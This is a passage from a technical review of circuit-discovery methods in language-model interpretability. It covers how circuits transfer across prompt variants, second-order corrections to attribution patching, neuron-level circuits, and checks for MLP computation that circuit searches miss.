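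The mixture doesn't have to be evenly balanced. Rai and colleagues varied the proportions of IOI and sequence completion prompts used to find a circuit in GPT-2 small. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as the circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful.

### Different edges, same behaviour

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the task the same. Each prompt starts with five tokens and a target token, followed by ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again. The model should predict the target next. The researchers drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the pretraining text, plus a control set that sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,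 which gave 75 circuits.

The main searches used ACDC rather than a gradient method. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits reached 88% to 96% accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG, a gradient method, reached 2% to 15%.

Circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer edges than circuits from the same band. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. The difference was statistically reliable in every model, which might suggest that the models have special circuitry for rare or common tokens.

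To test this, the researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges that appeared in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, adding these band-specific edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Only about 1% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

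They also repeated the analysis with EAP-IG. A circuit's accuracy on its own band was never more than 4.6 percentage points higher than on the others, even for circuits large enough to recover at least half of the model's accuracy. This suggests the result doesn't depend on ACDC, although the EAP-IG circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges.

Transfer was still better from rarer to more common tokens. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common tokens, while circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer tokens. ACDC kept more edges for the rarer bands, so a difference in circuit size is enough to produce one-way transfer. Circuit size can't explain the one-way results of Rai and colleagues, who kept the same share of edges each time, but circuits of equal size can still differ in how many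 generally useful edges they contain.

A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer. Only in the 410-million-parameter model did circuits perform significantly better on the frequency band they came from, by 1.9 percentage points (a statistically significant difference). In four of the five models, circuits from common nouns transferred better to rare nouns than circuits from rare nouns did to common ones. The direction of transfer on the copying task is therefore not a general effect of token frequency.

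### Source-level and edge-level scoring

These results depend on testing only the edges the search selected. Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, and the circuit contains only the edge from A to B. In edge-level scoring, B receives A's clean output, while C and D receive the counterfactual one. In source-level scoring, all three receive the clean output because A is part of the circuit.

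Source-level scoring therefore tests a larger circuit than the one being studied. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. The largest model's shared edges are missing most of what the task needs, but source-level scoring makes them look like a nearly complete circuit.

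Head-level tests of the IOI circuit have the same problem. A circuit can seem to transfer well in these tests because the unselected edges compensate for what it lacks.

### Evidence that the mechanism changed

Broad transfer would mean little if the test couldn't detect a real change of mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers to follow two rules. The first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

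Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers had the opposite effect. This showed that the two rules used different components before the search for circuits began.

ACDC then found clearly different circuits for the two rules. The average Jaccard index was 0.21 between circuits for different rules, compared with 0.79 between circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The tests that found broad transfer across frequency bands can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the mechanisms are this distinct and the model is this small.

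The researchers also intervened in the full Pythia models by taking the residual stream at the last token of a prompt from one band and inserting it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the prompts came from the same band. The intervention worked best in a late layer, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The test therefore shows that the answer takes the same form in every band, but not that the earlier layers compute it in the same way.

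Rai and colleagues treat the failure of each circuit on the other's prompts as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Exact patching makes that interpretation more plausible for names and letters in GPT-2 small. But two incomplete circuits for the same mechanism would also fail this way if each left out something the other variant needed. A stronger test would be to damage the edges found only in the letter circuit, in the full model, on both kinds of prompt. The mechanism differs if those edges matter only for letters, but if they matter for both, the search on ordinary names missed them.

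The token-frequency and entity-binding results are compatible. Copying a rare token follows the same rule as copying a common one, but finding the eighth box may require tracking position differently from finding the first. The frequency study also doesn't rule out specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component, because its circuits don't separate positions or features.

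### Many circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues found on IOI that even with the inputs fixed, two searches can return circuits that work equally well but share few edges. Their theoretical explanation assumes that the model is close to linear around the prompts, so that its output is roughly a sum of contributions from edges. The number of possible edge sets grows so quickly with the size of the model that some sets with little overlap must add up to nearly the same output. If the model scores the right answer high enough above the alternatives, these sets will also give the same answer. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on each of them separately.

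If many circuits fit each variant, a search can find different ones for reasons unrelated to the change in the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret their results this way. Overlap between circuits is also a poor predictor of transfer. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

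Splitting a task into variants can also let a circuit solve it by a shortcut. Chen and colleagues removed the edges of their three-edge IOI circuit from the IOI circuits they had already found. Average accuracy fell to 52.3%, and new searches that prohibited all three edges found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they searched on each name order separately, they found sparse circuits that worked well without those edges, and they concluded that no edge is essential. However, when the order is fixed, the right name is always in the same place, so training a mask could select a circuit that copies the first or second name without detecting the repetition. Testing each circuit on the other name order would reveal this, since a circuit that relied on position would choose the wrong name.

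### Rewording the prompt

Some studies of changed wording measure only how much the circuits overlap. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied language models that grade text, for example by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. They used a position-aware version of EAP to find circuits, then repeated the search with two rewordings on three tasks, in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

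The milder version rephrased the instruction. With 100 edges, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.54 to 0.74 with the original circuits, compared with 0.35 to 0.77 between circuits from separate halves of the data. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling does. The comparison slightly favors rewording, because the reworded prompts contained the same texts as the original prompts, while the two halves contained different texts.

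The second version also renamed labels, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:", and lowered the index to between 0.32 and 0.50. With only 50 edges, the index fell to 0.18 for Qwen on the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A circuit that depends this much on the wording of a label probably includes edges that process the template as well as edges that do the task.

The paraphrase test didn't measure faithfulness across wordings, so the circuits may have remained interchangeable even if their edges changed. Feldhus and colleagues suggest something similar for the larger Gemma-3-27B, where circuits from different halves of the data shared few edges but many components.

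Bayat Makou and colleagues find the same gap in two other studies. Sun (2025) compared full sets of edge scores and found that their stability across inputs predicts how well a model generalises, but didn't test whether the circuits' behaviour changes when the scores do. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits grouped by template in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, but didn't test the circuits from one template on prompts from another.

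### Pooling, clustering and voting

The simplest way to make a circuit work on more inputs is to search for it on a balanced pool of variants. This requires no new method, and Rai and colleagues' mixed-task results suggest that it can work in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Researchers should report faithfulness separately for each variant. However, a pooled circuit may contain two mechanisms, which makes it harder to interpret.

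**Clustering.** To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before building circuits:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm called k-means.
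5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

In the same three models, this separated whole tasks perfectly. In GPT-2 small, for example, it divided a mixture of IOI and sequence completion into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks.

Clustering was less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, the groups mostly matched the variants, but only four pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different variants. Random groups produced a visible boundary for two of the seven. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers had to specify the number of groups because the algorithm's automatic choice split the prompts too finely.

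A group is therefore a hypothesis about the mechanism. Errors in the gradient estimates that depend on wording could also produce groups, so it makes sense to repeat the scoring with exact patching on a few prompts from each group.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They compared circuits found under five conditions in Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping only the edges found in all five conditions was too strict, and in the largest model those edges recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Across these models, keeping the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the stricter set and the full circuit.

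Voting works well when the variants share a mechanism. If one variant in five uses its own mechanism, the vote removes that mechanism's edges, and the resulting circuit fails on the prompts that differ most. Testing for transfer before voting shows whether this is a risk. Repeated searches also take a lot of compute with ACDC, which used about 736 GPU-hours in this study, but EAP-IG needs little enough compute to make them routine.

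## Checking for nonlinear computation missed in MLP layers

An MLP block multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, applies an activation function f to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix:

h = f(W_in x), output = W_out h

Each number in h is the activation of one MLP neuron. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 blocks, or 36,864 in total. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated blocks, which multiply f(W_gate x) by a second signal, W_up x, to get h.

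The matrix multiplications are linear, so the nonlinear computation is in f and, in a gated block, in the product of the two signals. A circuit can miss it in several ways. The search may leave out an important block or misjudge its effect. The circuit may include the block without showing what its neurons compute. Scoring edges one at a time can also miss a neuron whose inputs matter only in combination.

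### Whether circuits leave out MLP blocks

EAP-IG usually includes MLP blocks, and in some models it includes nearly all of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits on six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They scored every attention head and MLP block on each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

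In the two 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each model has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit containing the top 10% of components has about 23. Since nearly all of these are MLP blocks, the circuit must include most of the MLP blocks in the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. Of the 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, 14 were MLP blocks.

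These circuits were consistent from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. On average, setting a task's own circuit to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than setting another task's circuit to zero. The results were similar when Li and Subramani used averages instead of zeros.

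If every circuit contains nearly the same MLP blocks, that would explain the lack of specificity, since removing most of a model's MLP blocks would damage almost any task. The blocks could still do different things on different tasks, because each block has thousands of neurons and different tasks can use different ones.

The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A block's presence in an EAP-IG circuit is therefore weak evidence about its role in the task.

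### The second-order error

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor series. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the second term as well. This is ½ dᵀHd, where d is the change that the patch makes to the activation and H contains the second derivatives. For a large model, H is far too big to store, but the calculation needs only its product with d:

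1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient ∇M(a), and keep the record of how the software calculated it.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with d, which gives a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The result is Hd.
4. Take the dot product of Hd with d, halve it and add it to the first-order estimate.

This takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching. If M(x) = x² and x falls from 1 to 0, the first-order estimate is −2 and the correction is +1, which gives the true effect of −1. In the earlier ReLU example, where the estimate was −2 and the true effect −0.8, the correction doesn't change the estimate because a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its corner. The correction works best for smooth functions and moderate changes.

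For larger changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each. If the third derivatives are bounded, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

Their main results are for attention heads. They measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Factual recall" means completing a statement of fact:

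| Task and model | First order | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Unlike EAP-IG, this version of integrated gradients changes one head at a time. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes that were too large for a second-order estimate.

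The errors in the last two rows of the table are puzzling. Averaging a head's slope along its own path should give its exact effect if the steps are small enough, but on IOI in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Since more steps didn't reduce the error, it probably has another cause, such as limited numerical precision or a mismatch between the exact patches and the gradient calculation. Factual recall in Gemma-2-2B may have the same problem, since two quite different corrections both left an error of about 41%. The 52% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much error the linear approximation causes.

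### Errors before and after the activation function

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps later in the network, not from the component being patched. Their own results for MLP neurons point the other way. They patched neurons both before the activation function (changing the neuron's input) and after it (changing its output). This table gives the median relative error:

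| Model | Where they patched | First order | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | Before activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pythia-410M | After activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Before activation function | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | After activation function | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Patching a neuron's input from z to z′ changes its output from f(z) to f(z′), so it has the same true effect as patching the output directly to f(z′). The two estimates differ only because the "before" estimate also replaces the activation function f with a straight line. Most of the 35% error must therefore come from that replacement.

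The argument for the opposite conclusion rests on a comparison with f″(z), the curvature of the activation function. Zhang and Wang found that f″(z) had almost no correlation with the curvature of the metric (0.04), and that using it as a correction gave errors above 750%. But f″(z) describes how the neuron's output curves, not how the metric does. Let G be the metric as a function of the neuron's output h = f(z). Then

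d²M/dz² = G′(h) · f″(z) + G″(h) · f′(z)²

The activation function contributes the whole first term, including the slope G′(h), which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. If G′(h) is 0.01, a correction that uses f″(z) alone is 100 times too large. The correlation could therefore be near zero even if the activation function were the only nonlinear step in the model.

The explanation fits attention heads better. Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, after the attention weights had been applied, and the correction still reduced the median error in Pythia-410M from 4.1% to 1.1%. That error comes from later in the network.

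For neurons, a much simpler remedy than second derivatives is to calculate f(z′) − f(z) exactly and multiply it by the gradient at the neuron's output. This needs no extra backward pass, and by the figures above it would reduce the error from about 35% to between 4% and 6%. The AtP* fix for queries and keys similarly recomputes one nonlinear step exactly. Zhang and Wang's version of AtP* only reduced the error for neuron inputs from 35.2% to 33.8%, as one would expect of a fix aimed at attention.

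The same problem affects edges into MLP blocks. EAP's gradient at a block's input is backpropagated through the activation functions of the block's neurons, so the score treats each function as linear. A better estimate would add the edge's change to the block's input, recompute the neurons, and multiply the changes in their outputs by the gradient at those outputs. GPT-2 small has only 1,014 edges into MLP blocks, so the extra computation would be manageable.

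### Deciding which estimates to trust

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score is

R = |dᵀHd| / (2 |∇M(a) · d|)

A score near 0 means the correction is small compared with the estimate, and a score near 1 means it's about as large. In a test on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all estimates, and 64% of those flags were false alarms.

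The reliability score can detect errors such as attribution patching's underestimate of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. On IOI, the head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of any head, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit with the top 26 heads would have left it out. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the corrected estimate of 0.404 moved it up to 12th.

The score already contains dᵀHd, the only hard part of the correction. Zhang and Wang suggest calculating the score for every component and correcting only the ones it flags, but correcting the rest takes almost no extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

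The correction can also improve whole circuits. Zhang and Wang completed six combinations of model and task on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, and the five-step version beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its distance from the full model (CMD) was 0.025, compared with 0.032 for EAP-IG. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where plain EAP had the lowest distance.

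### Correcting thousands of neurons with a few exact patches

Patching every neuron exactly is rarely practical, since a single MLP block in Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses 256 exact patches per block to improve the estimates for all the other neurons. The method relies on many of the neurons in a block having errors of the same sign on a single prompt.

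1. Estimate every neuron's effect with one backward pass.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw a small random sample from each group.
3. Patch the sampled neurons exactly and find their median error.
4. Spend the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that is still unpatched.

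The baseline used the same running time to compute exact patches for the largest estimates and left the rest uncorrected. Compared with this baseline, the method reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a block's neurons, the reductions were 14% to 18%.

The median error has to come from a random sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the average error on IOI and subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B nearly doubled. Neurons with large estimates evidently have different errors from typical ones.

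These gains matter less for circuit discovery than they seem to, because both the method and its baseline found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The improvement was mostly in small effects that a circuit would leave out. On subject-verb agreement, exact patches for the 32 largest estimates brought the total error below 1% of the total effect in about a third of the time. The correction is more useful when many small effects add up to something important.

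A second version measures each component's usual error on earlier prompts of the same task. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads, it reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Selection bias probably caused the increase, because the method had measured a head's error mainly on atypical prompts where the head's estimated effect was large. Zhang and colleagues also warn that accurate estimates for single components don't make a circuit faithful when all its components have to work together.

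### Circuits made of neurons

An accurate score for an MLP block shows how much the block matters, but not what it computes. One way to look inside is to use individual neurons as the circuit's components. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use h, the neurons themselves. They argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the block's output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. Their argument challenges many researchers' assumption that neuron circuits would be too large to be useful because models seem to spread concepts over many neurons.

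They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 pairs of prompts to find circuits and 40 to test them. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of individual numbers in the MLP block's output. They attribute this to the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with single neurons. Nothing acts on the individual output numbers in a similar way.

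The scoring method also affected circuit size. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of learned features with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP, where about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The test replaced neurons outside the circuit with their averages and left the rest of the original model unchanged.

Neurons can also reveal intermediate steps. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", RelP selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital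 to the state for most of 50 such questions. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, the groups don't give a complete account of the computation, but the interventions show that several of them do what their labels suggest.

Neuron circuits are much more task-specific than block circuits. Li and Subramani found that zeroing a task's own EAP-IG neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. But the neurons varied from prompt to prompt. A median of only 3.9% of the neurons in a single prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts.

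That figure may understate how stable neuron circuits are. In these models, the top 10% is about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons per prompt, most of which probably have tiny effects and nearly arbitrary ranks. The 3.9% that recur still amount to roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, and on most tasks, zeroing them did far more damage than zeroing the same number of random ones. There does seem to be a stable core, along with many other neurons that a stricter cut-off would remove.

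### Tasks that need neurons

Much of the evidence for the methods in this report comes from IOI, which is a poor test of whether a method finds computation in MLP neurons. The task depends mainly on attention heads that find and copy names, and when Li and Subramani set the IOI neuron circuit to zero, accuracy on IOI didn't change. A method could therefore misjudge every neuron and still produce a good IOI circuit.

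Two-digit addition is a better test. Zeroing the neurons in its circuit clearly reduced accuracy, and did so more than zeroing random neurons. Addition was also the only task whose circuit of whole heads and blocks was strongly specific to the task. The components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, and zeroing them removed only 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

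Addition also requires a step that isn't linear in the digits. In 47 + 65, the units add up to 12, so the model has to carry a one. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 9) from the two units digits would output zero until the sum reaches 10. Models may add numbers in other ways, but any correct method has to distinguish 7 + 2 from 7 + 3, which produces a carry. An edge score doesn't show where such a threshold lies.

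### Learned features and transcoders

Another option is to train new units to replace the neurons. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Sparse feature circuits use these features as components. A feature in an MLP block's output can show what the block wrote to the residual stream, but not how the block computed it.

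A transcoder takes the same input as the MLP block and learns to predict the block's output, using a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at a time. Each unit has its own threshold and input weights, so a researcher can see which earlier signals turned it on. However, the transcoder can compute the output in a different way from the block, and its output is never exactly right. Researchers usually put the difference between the two outputs into an error term that has no interpretation.

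Tracing connections between any of these units usually means holding some nonlinear steps fixed:

| Unit | What it reveals about the block | What the tracing holds fixed or treats as linear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP block | How much the block matters | Every neuron's activation function, at one or several inputs |
| Neuron, traced with RelP | Which neurons matter on this prompt | Each neuron's activation multiplier, the attention weights and the normalisation scale |
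| Sparse autoencoder feature | What the block's output contains | The steps between features, in whatever way the gradient method treats them |
| Transcoder feature | Which signals turn on each learned unit | Usually the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the set of active units |

Fixing these steps doesn't change the model's output on the original prompt, but the resulting graph can wrongly predict what would happen on a different prompt. SiLU, the activation function in Llama models, multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = −3, this multiplier is 0.047. If z rose to 3, a graph that kept the old multiplier would predict an output of 0.14, but the real output would be 2.86.

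Sparse autoencoder features don't seem to combine the strengths of blocks and neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. They tested the features in only one model because training an autoencoder for each layer of the other four would have taken too much compute. Starting with neurons takes less compute because they need no extra training.

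### Inputs that matter only together

Scoring each input separately can hide a nonlinear step even when every score is exact. Suppose the metric is

M = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

and both inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. Either input alone is enough to bring M to 1. Damaging x₁ leaves M at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so exact patching gives x₁ a score of zero, and the same goes for x₂. The gradient in the clean run is also zero, because M is flat once the sum exceeds 1. Yet changing both inputs lowers M from 1 to 0.

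The second-order correction doesn't help here because a flat function has no curvature, but integrated gradients do help. As both inputs move together from 0 to 1, the slope of M with respect to each input is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each input therefore gets an average slope of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full effect of 1. EAP-IG with five steps would give each input a score of 0.4.

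But integrated gradients can't show how the inputs combine. This table gives the size of the score for each input under three different rules:

| Metric | Damaging patch | Restoring patch | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂): either input is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1): both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2: the inputs add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

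Integrated gradients give the same score in all three cases, but comparing the results of patching in both directions distinguishes them. The difference between the two results is the interaction effect that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for attention heads. In these examples, the gradients at the two ends also give the right answers, so a researcher who already calculates both for the two-gradient shortcut could keep the scores separate without extra computation. On real models, these scores would still be estimates, and the pairs that look interesting would need exact patches.

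This test also misses some rules. Suppose M is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise (the XOR function). Changing both inputs leaves M the same, so a counterfactual that changes the answer has to change exactly one of them. The other input has the same value in both runs, so every method gives it a score of zero. Finding both inputs requires two sets of counterfactuals, one for each.

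The direct test for interactions is to patch components in pairs and compare the joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. Testing every pair of edges is infeasible, since GPT-2 small has about 528 million such pairs. Its 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks form only 12,090 pairs, few enough to test on a small set of prompts.

Second derivatives can also estimate interactions between components, but these are easy to confuse with the effect of patching one component alone. Zhang and Wang describe correcting the estimates for all components at once by multiplying H by d, the vector of changes in every component. Each component's correction then includes its interactions with all the others. If M = x₁x₂ and both inputs fall from 1 to 0, patching x₁ alone has an effect of −1, which the plain gradient estimates correctly. The combined calculation adds 0.5, making the estimate −0.5. To correct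 the estimate for a single patch, d must be zero everywhere except in the patched component. Zhang and Wang isolated each edge this way for their benchmark results.

### A neuron that never turns on during discovery

All of the problems so far concern neurons that do something on the discovery prompts. Now consider a neuron that computes

ReLU(x + z − 1.2)

where x varies between 0 and 1 and z is 0 on every discovery prompt, clean or counterfactual. The sum never gets above −0.2, so the neuron's output is always zero. Exact patches to x have no effect in either direction. The gradient, the second derivative and the average slope along any path between the prompts are all zero. A trained mask has no reason to keep the neuron's inputs, and the sparsity penalty removes them.

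On a prompt with z = 1, the neuron does respond to x. It computes ReLU(x − 0.2), so its output rises from 0 to 0.8 as x goes from 0 to 1. In the addition example, this could be a carry neuron when the search used only sums without a carry, such as 42 + 35.

This argument rests on arithmetic rather than on a finding about a particular model, and it applies to every method in this report. The neuron has no effect on the discovery prompts, so omitting it is correct for those prompts, and neither a better gradient nor exact patching can reveal it. The only remedy is to include prompts that activate it.

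Smooth activation functions reduce the problem slightly. With GELU instead of ReLU, changing x from 0 to 1 changes the neuron's output by 0.05 when z = 0 and by 0.71 when z = 1. The neuron would get a small score on the discovery prompts, but probably too small to pass a cut-off.

Transfer tests don't always expose such a neuron. If the circuit includes the whole MLP block for some other reason, along with the edge that carries x, it also includes the neuron. The circuit may then work on the new prompts even though nobody who described it knew about the neuron. The result also depends on the ablation. If the edge that carries z is outside the circuit, but z is 1 in both the new prompt and its counterfactual, counterfactual ablation still supplies the right value and the neuron turns on. Replacing z with its average over the discovery prompts would supply 0 and keep the neuron off.

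It is more reliable to look for these neurons in the full model:

1. Run the discovery prompts and record the range of each neuron's activation. This takes one forward pass per prompt and covers every neuron at once.
2. Run the new prompts and list the neurons whose activations go well outside that range.
3. Run the new prompts again with all the listed neurons held at their average from the discovery prompts, and measure the change in the metric.
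4. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons that stayed within their range.
5. If the listed neurons matter much more than the random ones, divide them into smaller groups and repeat, to find the ones responsible.

Li and Subramani's results suggest that the check is worth running. Neuron circuits for different tasks had almost no overlap, except for the two sets of science questions, so a search on one task will miss most of the neurons that matter for another. Li and Subramani ranked neurons by score and didn't record which ones were inactive, so their results don't show how often a neuron is inactive on one kind of prompt and important on another.

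If the neurons found in this way account for a circuit's failure on new prompts, the circuit may still correctly describe the discovery set. On the new prompts, the model was using a part of its mechanism that it did not use on the discovery prompts, and a search that includes the new prompts can find it. If holding the neurons fixed changes nothing, the failure has some other cause, and exact patches on the edges into the MLP blocks are the next thing to try.
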